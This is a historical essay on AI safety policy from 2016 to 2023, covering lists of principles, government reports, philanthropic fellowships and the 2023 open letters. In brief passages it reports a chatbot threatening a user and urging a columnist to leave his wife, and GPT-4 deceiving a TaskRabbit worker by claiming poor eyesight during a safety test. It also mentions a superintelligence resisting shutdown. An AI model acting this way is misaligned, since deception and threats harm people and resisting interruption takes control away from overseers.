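In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) make the sharpest case against borrowing the model. They argue that the 2017 process promoted *longtermism*, the view that protecting the far future is among our most important moral duties, while restricting public engagement and strengthening industry's control over AI policy. They are right that the public was excluded, since the meeting was invitation-only and held with a promise of discretion. But the long-term principles did little at first to set governments'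 agendas, as the documents of 2019 show.

### A resolution in California

In 2018, California's legislature became the first to take up the Asilomar principles. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) in April. He expected AI to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". He wanted to start a conversation among his colleagues, according to Nick-Kearney's *Kiley: How Should the State Handle AI Legislation?*, and FLI and MIRI backed him. The Assembly passed the resolution in June and the Senate passed it on 30 August. It ended up with 73 sponsors, according to the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018).

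The California Legislature's *Assembly Concurrent Resolution No. 215* (2018) reprinted all 23 principles, expressed support for them as "guiding values" for AI and AI policy, and told the chief clerk to send copies to Kiley, but did nothing else. A concurrent resolution records the opinion of both houses, and a sponsor can cite it when later proposing a law, but it cannot create a duty, a penalty or an agency. It does not go to the governor, as Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* explains. California legislators pass many of these resolutions. The California Globe counted 229 Assembly concurrent resolutions in the 2023–24 session and gives the naming of a women's health month as a typical use.

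In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute called the vote "an important and historic show of support" but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

Five years later another Assembly member introduced a nearly identical resolution. By then ChatGPT was famous and the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly warned of extinction. The staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), nevertheless stated that the resolution did not specifically address that threat. Yet principle 21, which the analyst had copied in full a page earlier, names existential risks. If the committee's own analyst could overlook this in 2023, probably few members voted for the 2018 resolution with extinction in mind. The Assembly passed the new resolution by 74 votes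 to none, according to the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), and sent it to the Senate. That same month the legislature also endorsed a quite different list, President Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", in the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023).

### What governments wrote instead

In April 2019 a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements that include human oversight, privacy, and "technical robustness and safety". The following month the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI with five principles for AI systems and five pieces of advice for governments. Six non-members joined its 36 members, which made 42 countries. The G20 took over the OECD's principles in June and so added China, Russia and India to their supporters.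 UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a longer recommendation in November 2021. (The United States was not a member at the time.)

All of this is *soft law*, meaning principles, codes and promises that no court enforces. The wording on safety differs more than the common label suggests:

| Document | Who agreed to it | On safety | On superintelligence or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | At least 90% of participants | Systems "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", verifiably so where feasible | Separate principles on existential risk, self-improvement and superintelligence |
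| EU expert group, 2019 | 52 appointed experts | Systems that "reliably behave as intended", with a fallback plan | A short passage on long-term concerns; superintelligence only in a footnote |
| OECD, 2019 | 42 governments | No "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions | Nothing |
| G20, 2019 | 19 countries and the EU | As in the OECD text | Nothing |
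| UNESCO, 2021 | 193 governments | Prevent and eliminate "unwanted harms" and weaknesses that attackers could exploit | Nothing, though it warns that AI may one day challenge people's sense of their own agency |

Asilomar's principle on safety has a close counterpart in every one of these texts, but its principles on capability caution, existential risk, self-improving systems and avoiding a race between developers have almost none. The OECD principles use the language of product safety, which requires a manufacturer to consider how customers might foreseeably misuse a ladder or a drill. This language helps people who write regulations, because courts have long experience of deciding what is "unreasonable". It works less well for a danger that has no precedent and that courts would not survive.

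None of these groups was editing FLI's list, so in most cases nobody can say when the long-term risks were dropped. The EU group is an exception. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that he had helped to draft a set of "red lines", things Europe should never do with AI. They included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. Other members objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines use "critical concerns" instead. The footnote on superintelligence adds that many people consider it unrealistic. The group's 52 members included Tallinn, who advocated for attention to long-term risks.

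Some lists of principles still covered long-term risk. The Beijing AI Principles, which a group of Chinese universities, institutes and companies issued in May 2019, encourage continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Two years earlier, the guests at Asilomar had been mostly American and European, and according to Slate Star Codex they regretted having so few contacts among Chinese researchers. In 2024 the OECD revised its safety principle to call for ways to override, repair or shut down systems that behave in undesired ways. This is a mild version of what FLI's research agenda had called "control".

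By 2019 there were so many lists that academics had begun to count them. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich searched for ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, and published the results as *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They found 84 documents, 88% of them issued after 2016, and sorted their contents into eleven themes:

| Theme | Documents, out of 84 |
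|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No theme appeared in all 84 documents. Jobin and her colleagues counted safety under non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, together with security and much else, so safety has no row of its own. A high count for non-maleficence is therefore a poor measure of how many authors had thought about systems that escape control. Documents that used the same word also differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who had to act on it. In one document, "transparency" might mean publishing source code, and in another, telling customers that they are talking to a machine. The sample included many documents from the United States and Europe but none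 from an African or South American government acting alone.

### Principles and rules

Many critics thought the lists did more harm than good. Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies embraced ethics because it made binding rules look unnecessary. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argued that broad principles would not have the same effect in AI as in medicine. Doctors, he wrote, share the aim of helping the patient, have a long professional tradition and tested ways of applying their principles, and can lose their licence, while none of this was true of AI developers.

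Mittelstadt's argument about what principles do by themselves is hard to answer. Wagner's argument depends on what would have happened without the principles, and the evidence is mixed. The United States endorsed the OECD principles and passed no general law on AI. But the European Commission proposed binding rules in April 2021, only two years after its experts published their guidelines, so voluntary guidelines did not prevent binding rules there.

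Defenders reply that principles help prepare for law by settling its vocabulary. The best test of this claim is the definition of an "AI system" in the OECD's 2019 recommendation. Regulators need a definition to know whom a rule covers, but it is difficult to write. Firms can escape one that is too narrow by changing their methods, while one that is too broad covers spreadsheets. The OECD's definition covers any "machine-based system" that can pursue "human-defined objectives" by producing predictions, advice or decisions that affect its surroundings, whether physical or virtual. Congress used almost exactly the OECD's wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and Biden's 2023 executive order adopted the act's definition. The OECD revised its text in November 2023, and EU negotiators put a near copy of the revised version into the AI Act.

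The OECD does well on this test. Governments that had already agreed on a definition did not need to negotiate a new one, and companies selling in several countries faced similar terms. But a definition determines only who is covered, and lawmakers still had to decide what those people must do. A technical committee might also have written the definition without any principles. UNESCO explicitly declined to offer a single definition, reasoning that it would have to change with the technology, and the Asilomar list does not contain one either. The Future of Life Institute mainly gained standing. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), it still introduced itself to the UN as the creator of one of the earliest tools for governing AI.

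The 2023 revision adopted one idea that AI safety researchers had pressed for years. The OECD replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit objectives", because a system may learn aims from its training data that nobody stated. The earlier wording had assumed that people choose a machine's objectives, which Bostrom and Russell had warned they might fail to do.

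## Governments study the question, 2016 to 2021

The White House and the British Parliament began studying what AI would mean for government in the spring of 2016, three years before the OECD adopted its AI principles. Around the same time, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. China, an American commission and the British government later produced their own plans and recommendations. All these texts mention machines that might match people or escape human control, but usually only in a few sentences.

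### The White House inquiry

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July 2016, and more than 2,000 people attended. Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted the one on safety and control, in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Dario Amodei spoke there, a week after he and his colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The office also asked the public for written comments and received 161.

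MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints some of the comments on long-term risk. MIRI chose them for their subject, so they don't show what most respondents thought. Bostrom's institute, FHI, listed four research topics it called "shovel ready", including how to build a program with no incentive to resist interruption. A respondent from Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted to leave doomsday scenarios to science fiction and "high-school debate clubs".

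The AAAI, the association of AI researchers, told the White House in its reply that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. But it also called for urgent research to make AI safer and for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It argued that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. Bostrom would have disagreed, since a superintelligence might try to stop people from switching it off, and an ordinary autopilot does not. Still, the AAAI had shown officials how to support safety research without taking a position on superintelligence.

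The officials published their conclusions on 12 October as the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. About half a page of the roughly 40 pages of text covers the intelligence explosion, including the possibility of people ending up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

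Their argument did not require the fears to be false. Suppose that the best policy for the next few years is J if the fears are justified and N if they are not. The officials claimed that the two were "almost exactly the same":

J ≈ N

The officials thought general AI was at least decades away, and that the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems AI already caused, while paying for some research on longer-term problems. If they were right, a government could decide what to do now without knowing how likely superintelligence is.

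The first difficulty is the forecast, because the officials themselves cited a review that found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead are rarely better than coin flips. They also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, only four years after the end of the period in which the covering letter considered it very unlikely.

The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and Obama administration officials wanted a steady increase, mainly because they expected AI to raise economic growth. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, had told one of the workshops that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". Someone who took the risk of extinction seriously might still want to spend more, but would want much of the increase to go to safety, and might hesitate to speed up other AI research.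 The officials could have answered that private companies would drive most progress anyway, so federal restraint would achieve little, but they did not discuss the question.

Even so, several of their 23 recommendations were useful to people worried about advanced AI. They reprinted the five problems of Amodei's cleaning robot almost in full and, like the AAAI, called for "a mature field of AI safety engineering". They also wanted a committee of officials to watch for milestones in AI and report on them regularly to senior leaders, and they asked companies to warn the government when a milestone might be close. Researchers at the workshops had suggested what to look for:

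- a single system that copes with broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework;
- a single method that does what had previously required several;
- progress on a specific technical problem, above all "transfer learning", in which a program trained to translate English into Spanish, for example, then learns more quickly to translate Chinese or write Russian poetry.

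By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, could translate and write poetry without separate training for either, although no robot could keep house as well as a person. An official who was watching for household robots as a sign of progress would have missed this more important change. The officials did foresee that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor.

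A companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, went further. It came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, and set priorities for government funding. One of the plan's seven strategies concerns safety and security, and includes a paragraph headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The paragraph says AI systems may eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement" and calls for research on four responses: systems that check their own behavior against their designers' original goals, ways to confine a system during testing, ways for machines to learn people's values, and values that provably survive when a system modifies itself. MIRI and FHI had been working on the same problems for years, and the plan cites FLI's research agenda.

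The first document advised policymakers that they could mostly leave superintelligence aside, while the second advised funding agencies to pay for research on how to control it. The Computing Research Association (2016) noted that the second received less press. In a Wired interview that month, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016), Obama took a view similar to the first document's. He said most people were worrying less about the singularity than about whether a machine would take their job. But he also saw "some prudence" in benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching.

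MIRI called the White House report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. That was a reasonable reaction from an institute that had no foundation grants three years earlier. But Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the report for comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public.

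Hibbard's practical complaint was about transparency, and he would make the same complaint about the Asilomar principles a few months later. The officials had asked for openness about AI that state and local agencies bought with federal grants, but Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced system. He admitted that this could help people build dangerous AI, so he proposed that governments search for powerful AI systems as they already search for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This was more definite than anything in the White House report, though he did not explain how inspectors would find a program that its owner wanted to hide.

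Neither reading had much effect on policy in the short run. Donald Trump won the presidential election four weeks after the report appeared, and his administration had no obligation to follow it. The research plan lasted longer, and officials reissued it with additions in 2019.

### Two committees in Westminster

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry partly because ministers could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), came out on the same day as the White House's and gives general AI one paragraph. The committee's members wrote that nobody had yet built it and that people still disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible. They ended the paragraph with the warning from Hawking and his co-authors about humanity's worst mistake, and did not say whether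 they agreed.

The MPs spent four paragraphs on how to verify that an AI system works as intended. Witnesses told them that the usual ways of checking software would not work for systems that keep changing once in use. The MPs cited two examples of current work, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and DeepMind's collaboration with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch", code that lets people interrupt a system without it learning to avoid the interruption. FHI had recommended largely the same subjects to the White House, but the MPs presented them as ordinary quality control.

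AI safety researchers had taken part in the inquiry from early on. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint submission from FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI appeared as a witness. He told the MPs that Britain was "world-leading" in research on governing AI and had the "intellectual leadership". The MPs wrote in their conclusions that Britain was "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI and well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership". An institute's words can rarely be traced so directly into an official text, although British MPs had little reason to reject praise for Britain.

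The joint evidence also proposed a commission like Baroness Warnock's, which had examined the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, though the researchers deserve only part of the credit because the innovation charity Nesta had made a similar proposal. The MPs thought it "too soon" for sector-wide regulations. The government replied in January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016), and did not create the commission. Later that year it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which concentrated on AI and data already in use.

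The House of Lords set up its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), was more dismissive than the MPs had been. The peers wrote in the summary that they had discussed "the prospects of superintelligent machines" but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". This went further than the White House, which had argued only that long-term fears should not change policy for the moment, because the Lords implied that the fears were about the wrong things. The day after the report came out, the Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) cited Hawking and objected that the committee had left out the most worrying subject.

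The Lords also proposed a code of five principles, the last of which would forbid giving AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Taken literally, this would rule out autonomous weapons and many of the systems that Bostrom feared. But the peers were mainly interested in present uses. Their chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, spoke of a "unique opportunity to shape AI positively for the public's benefit" in the UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018).

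### Competition with China

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns research, industry and applications, but it also lists lost jobs, invasions of privacy and threats to social stability among AI's risks, and calls for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. "Controllable" can mean that people control the machine or that the state controls the technology and its users.

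The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in a sentence on global governance, which calls for more research on shared international problems such as "robot alienation". The term is a literal translation of a Chinese phrase that suggests machines turning against their makers. The State Council did not explain it, and so brief a mention doesn't establish that Chinese leaders shared Bostrom's worries, but it does show that whoever drafted the plan knew of those worries and considered them respectable enough for a state document.

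Many American officials saw the plan mainly as a challenge, and wanted advisers who understood both AI and national security. Open Philanthropy helped to supply them by giving $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Jason Matheny launched at Georgetown University in Washington in January 2019. The grant was over 30 times what MIRI had raised from all its donors in 2013. Matheny had directed IARPA, the research-funding agency of the American intelligence services, and had worked at FHI earlier in his career.

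CSET's staff wrote mostly about subjects that officials already cared about, such as computer chips, Chinese research and visas for foreign scientists. Few of their papers mentioned extinction. Their research gave people interested in AI safety a reputation for useful, well-documented work, and some of them later moved into government. But work on how to stay ahead of China can encourage the kind of race that OpenAI's Charter had warned against, and nobody has found a good way to weigh these two effects against each other.

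Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which included Matheny and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Its 756-page final report, published in March 2021, opens with a warning that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners wanted Congress to raise non-military spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

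The commission discussed more general AI only briefly. It accepted that advances towards such AI might bring sudden leaps in ability and new risks, and advised the government to monitor progress and make sure that AI systems stay aligned with the country's goals and values. This added little to the recommendations of 2016, but it showed that the idea of alignment had reached a group of technology executives and former defence officials. The commission did not propose an agency to do the monitoring or say how to respond to alarming findings.

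The commissioners took loss of control more seriously in war. They feared that automated systems on opposing sides might react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone could intervene. They asked the United States to state publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted these countries would comply with it.

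### Britain's strategy of 2021

In Britain, two new organisations were trying to turn concerns about AI into work that civil servants could use. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who had written a reply to Etzioni with Russell, led a research programme at FHI that became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In a research agenda published in 2018, Dafoe addressed the political and economic questions that Pueyo had found missing, including how governments and companies would compete over AI, what institutions might restrain them, and what a good outcome would look like. GovAI also trained young researchers, several of whom later worked in AI companies and government. It left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, and so avoided the hiring freeze that was gradually forcing FHI to close.

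Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, originally called Alpenglow, in 2019. Unlike GovAI, which mainly did research, the centre mainly advised officials on AI, engineered pandemics and other extreme risks. In June 2021 its founders and Toby Ord published *Future Proof*, a set of proposals for making Britain more resilient to such risks. On AI, they urged the government to follow technical progress more closely and to recruit more people who understood it.

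Three months later, on 22 September 2021, ministers published the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Most of it is about investment, skills and business, but in a short passage on safety, ministers wrote that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. They acknowledged that general AI might sound like science fiction, but wrote that concern about its safety was not confined to the fringes of the field. They promised to monitor AI progress more precisely, assess whether government had enough technical expertise, and work out how the public sector could help prevent catastrophic risks.

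The passage takes up a few paragraphs in a document of about 60 pages, and it created no agency, budget or legal duty. But it went further than any of the other texts, because ministers had endorsed the concern in the government's own name. Only three years earlier, the Lords had contrasted that concern with what they saw as the real risks.

Supporters of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience have credited it with helping to shape the strategy. The timing fits, and so does the content, since *Future Proof* had asked for closer monitoring and more expertise shortly before ministers promised to look at both. The centre's staff also spent much of their time talking to officials. But these ideas had many other advocates. The White House report had recommended monitoring AI milestones in 2016, and OpenAI had asked governments to measure progress when it announced GPT-2. In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone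 of CSER and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a detailed proposal for how governments could do it. (Whittlestone joined the centre herself the following year, which makes the credit harder still to divide.)

Settling the matter would require the drafts of the strategy or an account by the officials who wrote the passage, and the government has published neither. The centre probably helped, but it is much less likely that the sentence would have been missing without it, because by 2021 ministers could have heard the same advice from researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and London. Officials gave the passage little practical effect until the government changed course in 2023.

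### Fellows in Congress

In the United States, some philanthropic money went to people working inside government. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical staff, so they often accept *fellows*, experts whose salaries an outside organisation pays for a year or so. The National Science and Technology Council had encouraged a similar practice in 2016, advising agencies to make full use of temporary exchanges to bring in people who understood AI.

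In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, mainly through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped set up. Some worked for legislators and committees that were drafting AI policy. Critics quoted in the article feared that the fellows would direct attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. Others suspected that the rules Open Philanthropy favoured, such as licences for the most advanced systems, would protect the leading AI companies from smaller competitors.

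Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its then director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Dustin Moskovitz, who provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, had invested in Anthropic. These ties were a good reason for disclosure, but they explain the funder's motives less well, since it was already paying for AI safety research in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed.

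Horizon defended the programme and its fellows, saying that it takes no side on legislation, that the host offices choose their fellows and direct their work, and that donors have no part in selecting or placing them. Open Philanthropy also denied that it was serving the interests of AI companies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar fellowship since 1973, sending scientists to Congress, often with money from professional societies.

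Horizon's reply addresses the charge that a donor gives the fellows orders. But a donor that pays for a programme on emerging technology will tend to attract applicants who already share its concerns and don't need orders. The offices also get the fellows' help for free, while a group worried about biased hiring software may not have the money to send anyone. The articles established who was paying and where the fellows worked, but they did not identify a bill that a fellow had changed to suit a donor. Any such bill would have been hard to find, because staff rarely sign what they draft.

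That December, Politico reported that companies including Microsoft and Google were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The same month, it described the role in President Biden's executive order on AI of RAND, a large research organisation that Matheny had led since 2022. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Like Horizon, it defended its independence. A rule against outside salaries would have ended the fellowships funded by philanthropists and companies, but it would not have affected RAND, whose staff could advise the White House without working there.

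## ChatGPT and the two public statements of 2023

When British ministers wrote about non-aligned AI in 2021, few of their voters had used a program that could hold a conversation. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released one, ChatGPT, free on the web as a research preview. It gained a million users in five days, by Altman's count. It was a modest step as research, because programmers had been able to pay for access to similar language models for some time, but now anyone could type a question in plain English and get a fluent answer. Politicians tried it too. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a California congressman with a degree in computer science, introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written on his instructions, urging Congress to pay attention to AI.

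Kingdon found that people often come to see a condition as a problem for government only after a disaster. With AI safety, a popular product, ChatGPT, had that effect. Officials who had relied on Bostrom or Russell to tell them what machines might do could now try one themselves, although a chatbot that writes passable essays is far less capable than a machine that could defeat its makers.

ChatGPT also intensified competition between companies. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February, and its chief executive said he wanted people to know that he had made Google "dance". A week later the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It had already threatened a student who published its hidden instructions. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to a few questions. One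 of the world's largest companies had released a product that behaved in ways its makers had not intended or foreseen, although the results were mostly comic.

OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March. In a safety test before the release, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, with some help from the testers, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It claimed to have poor eyesight. OpenAI described the test publicly but did not disclose the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it.

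### A pause of six months

The Future of Life Institute's next open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked whether we should risk "loss of control of our civilization", let machines flood the world with propaganda, or let them take over fulfilling jobs, but it did not use the word "extinction".

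The pause would have applied only to training systems larger than GPT-4, which only a handful of companies could afford, so it was narrower than some headlines suggested. Companies could have kept selling their existing products and developing smaller systems. FLI wanted them to use the pause to agree on safety rules, audited by outside experts, that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". As legal precedent, it cited the OECD's principle that AI should pose no "unreasonable safety risk". The precedent was weak because the OECD principles are not binding, and a manufacturer can avoid unreasonable risk while considerable doubt about a product's safety remains.

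The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but did not say who would verify it. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it suggested measuring a system's power by the total computation used in training and applying the pause above some threshold. OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders did not know where the threshold would lie. They also could not tell whether a company's computers were training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. If the companies did not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

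The rest of the letter was more practical. FLI asked for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power, and watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material. It also asked for independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and institutions to help people cope with the economic and political disruption. A sympathetic minister in 2013 would have found hardly any proposals to adopt, but the letter contained seven, and officials could take up most of them without believing in superintelligence.

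Critics worried that a pause would let other countries catch up. FLI replied that six months was too short for that, but admitted that the safety work it wanted would take longer than six months. A longer pause would have allowed more of that work, but it would also have given other countries more time to catch up. FLI seems to have valued the proposal partly as a way to "channel the political will".

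FLI's staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. They meant to keep it confidential until they were ready, but someone shared it on social media, and pranksters added false names, reportedly including China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. LeCun said he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. FLI tightened its procedure and vouched for the signatories "on top of the list", which suggests it was less sure about the rest. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March. The total reached 27,565 by 5 May and eventually passed 30,000.

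Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu signed the letter. So did Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, and a few researchers at DeepMind, including FLI's co-founder Krakovna. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign. Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Bill Gates told Reuters that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem.

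Musk's signature invited suspicion because he had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March. His behavior also fits FLI's more sympathetic explanation for the companies' silence, which was that they would like a pause but felt pressure to continue while their rivals did.

Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he argued that a six-month pause was far too short, and that building a superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He at least explained how a ban might be enforced, though few governments would risk a war over a danger they were not sure existed. The next day a reporter quoted his prediction at a White House press briefing, to some laughter.

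Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun, and had spent a decade at Google. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had resigned so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He said that Google had acted responsibly. He had not signed the pause letter, and told CNN that if Americans stopped working on AI, the Chinese would not.

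### Twenty-two words

On 30 May more than 350 researchers and executives signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. In its single 22-word sentence, they declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, published the statement. Open Philanthropy had given the center about $5 million the year before. Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, later told Canadian MPs that he had initiated the statement.

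The organisers kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about the nature of the risk, or about what to do, could all sign. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. He thought a long list would dilute the message. Krueger told the MPs that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would harm their careers. The center therefore wanted to create "common knowledge", in which experts know that their colleagues are worried and that their colleagues know the same about them. The postdoc and the professor who hid their shared interest from each other before the Asilomar conference did not have this knowledge.

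The comparison with pandemics reminded governments of a recent and expensive failure to prepare. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He added that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. A week earlier, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body for AI similar to the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. As with autonomous weapons, however, its inspectors would be looking for software, which anyone who obtains it can copy.

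In the headline of its press release, the center described the risk from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had said only that both should be priorities, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign beside someone who put it at 50%. People with different estimates could likewise endorse the Asilomar principle on expected impact.

The center first approached a few prominent scientists, including Hinton, and the text then spread to the laboratories. The center checked each signature by email or personal contact. The signatories included 38 people from Google DeepMind, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Gates, Sutskever and Congressman Lieu signed, but nobody in Meta's leadership did.

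The simplest reason the three company heads signed this time is that the statement required nothing of them. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the pause letter called for restrictions, while the May statement called for none but put more emphasis on existential risk. A chief executive who signed the pause letter would have had to stop his company's most important project or explain why he hadn't. It also helped that rivals were signing together, so no company would be the only one whose leader called its products dangerous.

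Hendrycks offered a kinder explanation, calling the statement a "coming-out" for executives who had expressed their fears only in private. This is true of some signatories but not of Altman, who wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hassabis and his co-founder Legg had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. These men did not invent their worries in 2023 to advertise a chatbot, though they may have noticed that expressing them did not hurt the chatbot commercially.

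### Hype, plausibility and self-interest

Some of the angriest critics of the pause letter were researchers whose work FLI had cited to support it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, argued that large language models string together likely words without understanding them, absorb prejudices from the web, and use a lot of energy. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. FLI listed it first among its evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, although the four researchers did not think language models had such intelligence.

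Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter on 31 March 2023. They said that talk of powerful digital minds was hype that made companies' products seem more capable than they were and obscured who was responsible for them. They argued that AI was already causing harm through exploited workers, a flood of synthetic text, and the concentration of power in a few firms. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability, and agreed with some of FLI's requests, including watermarking.

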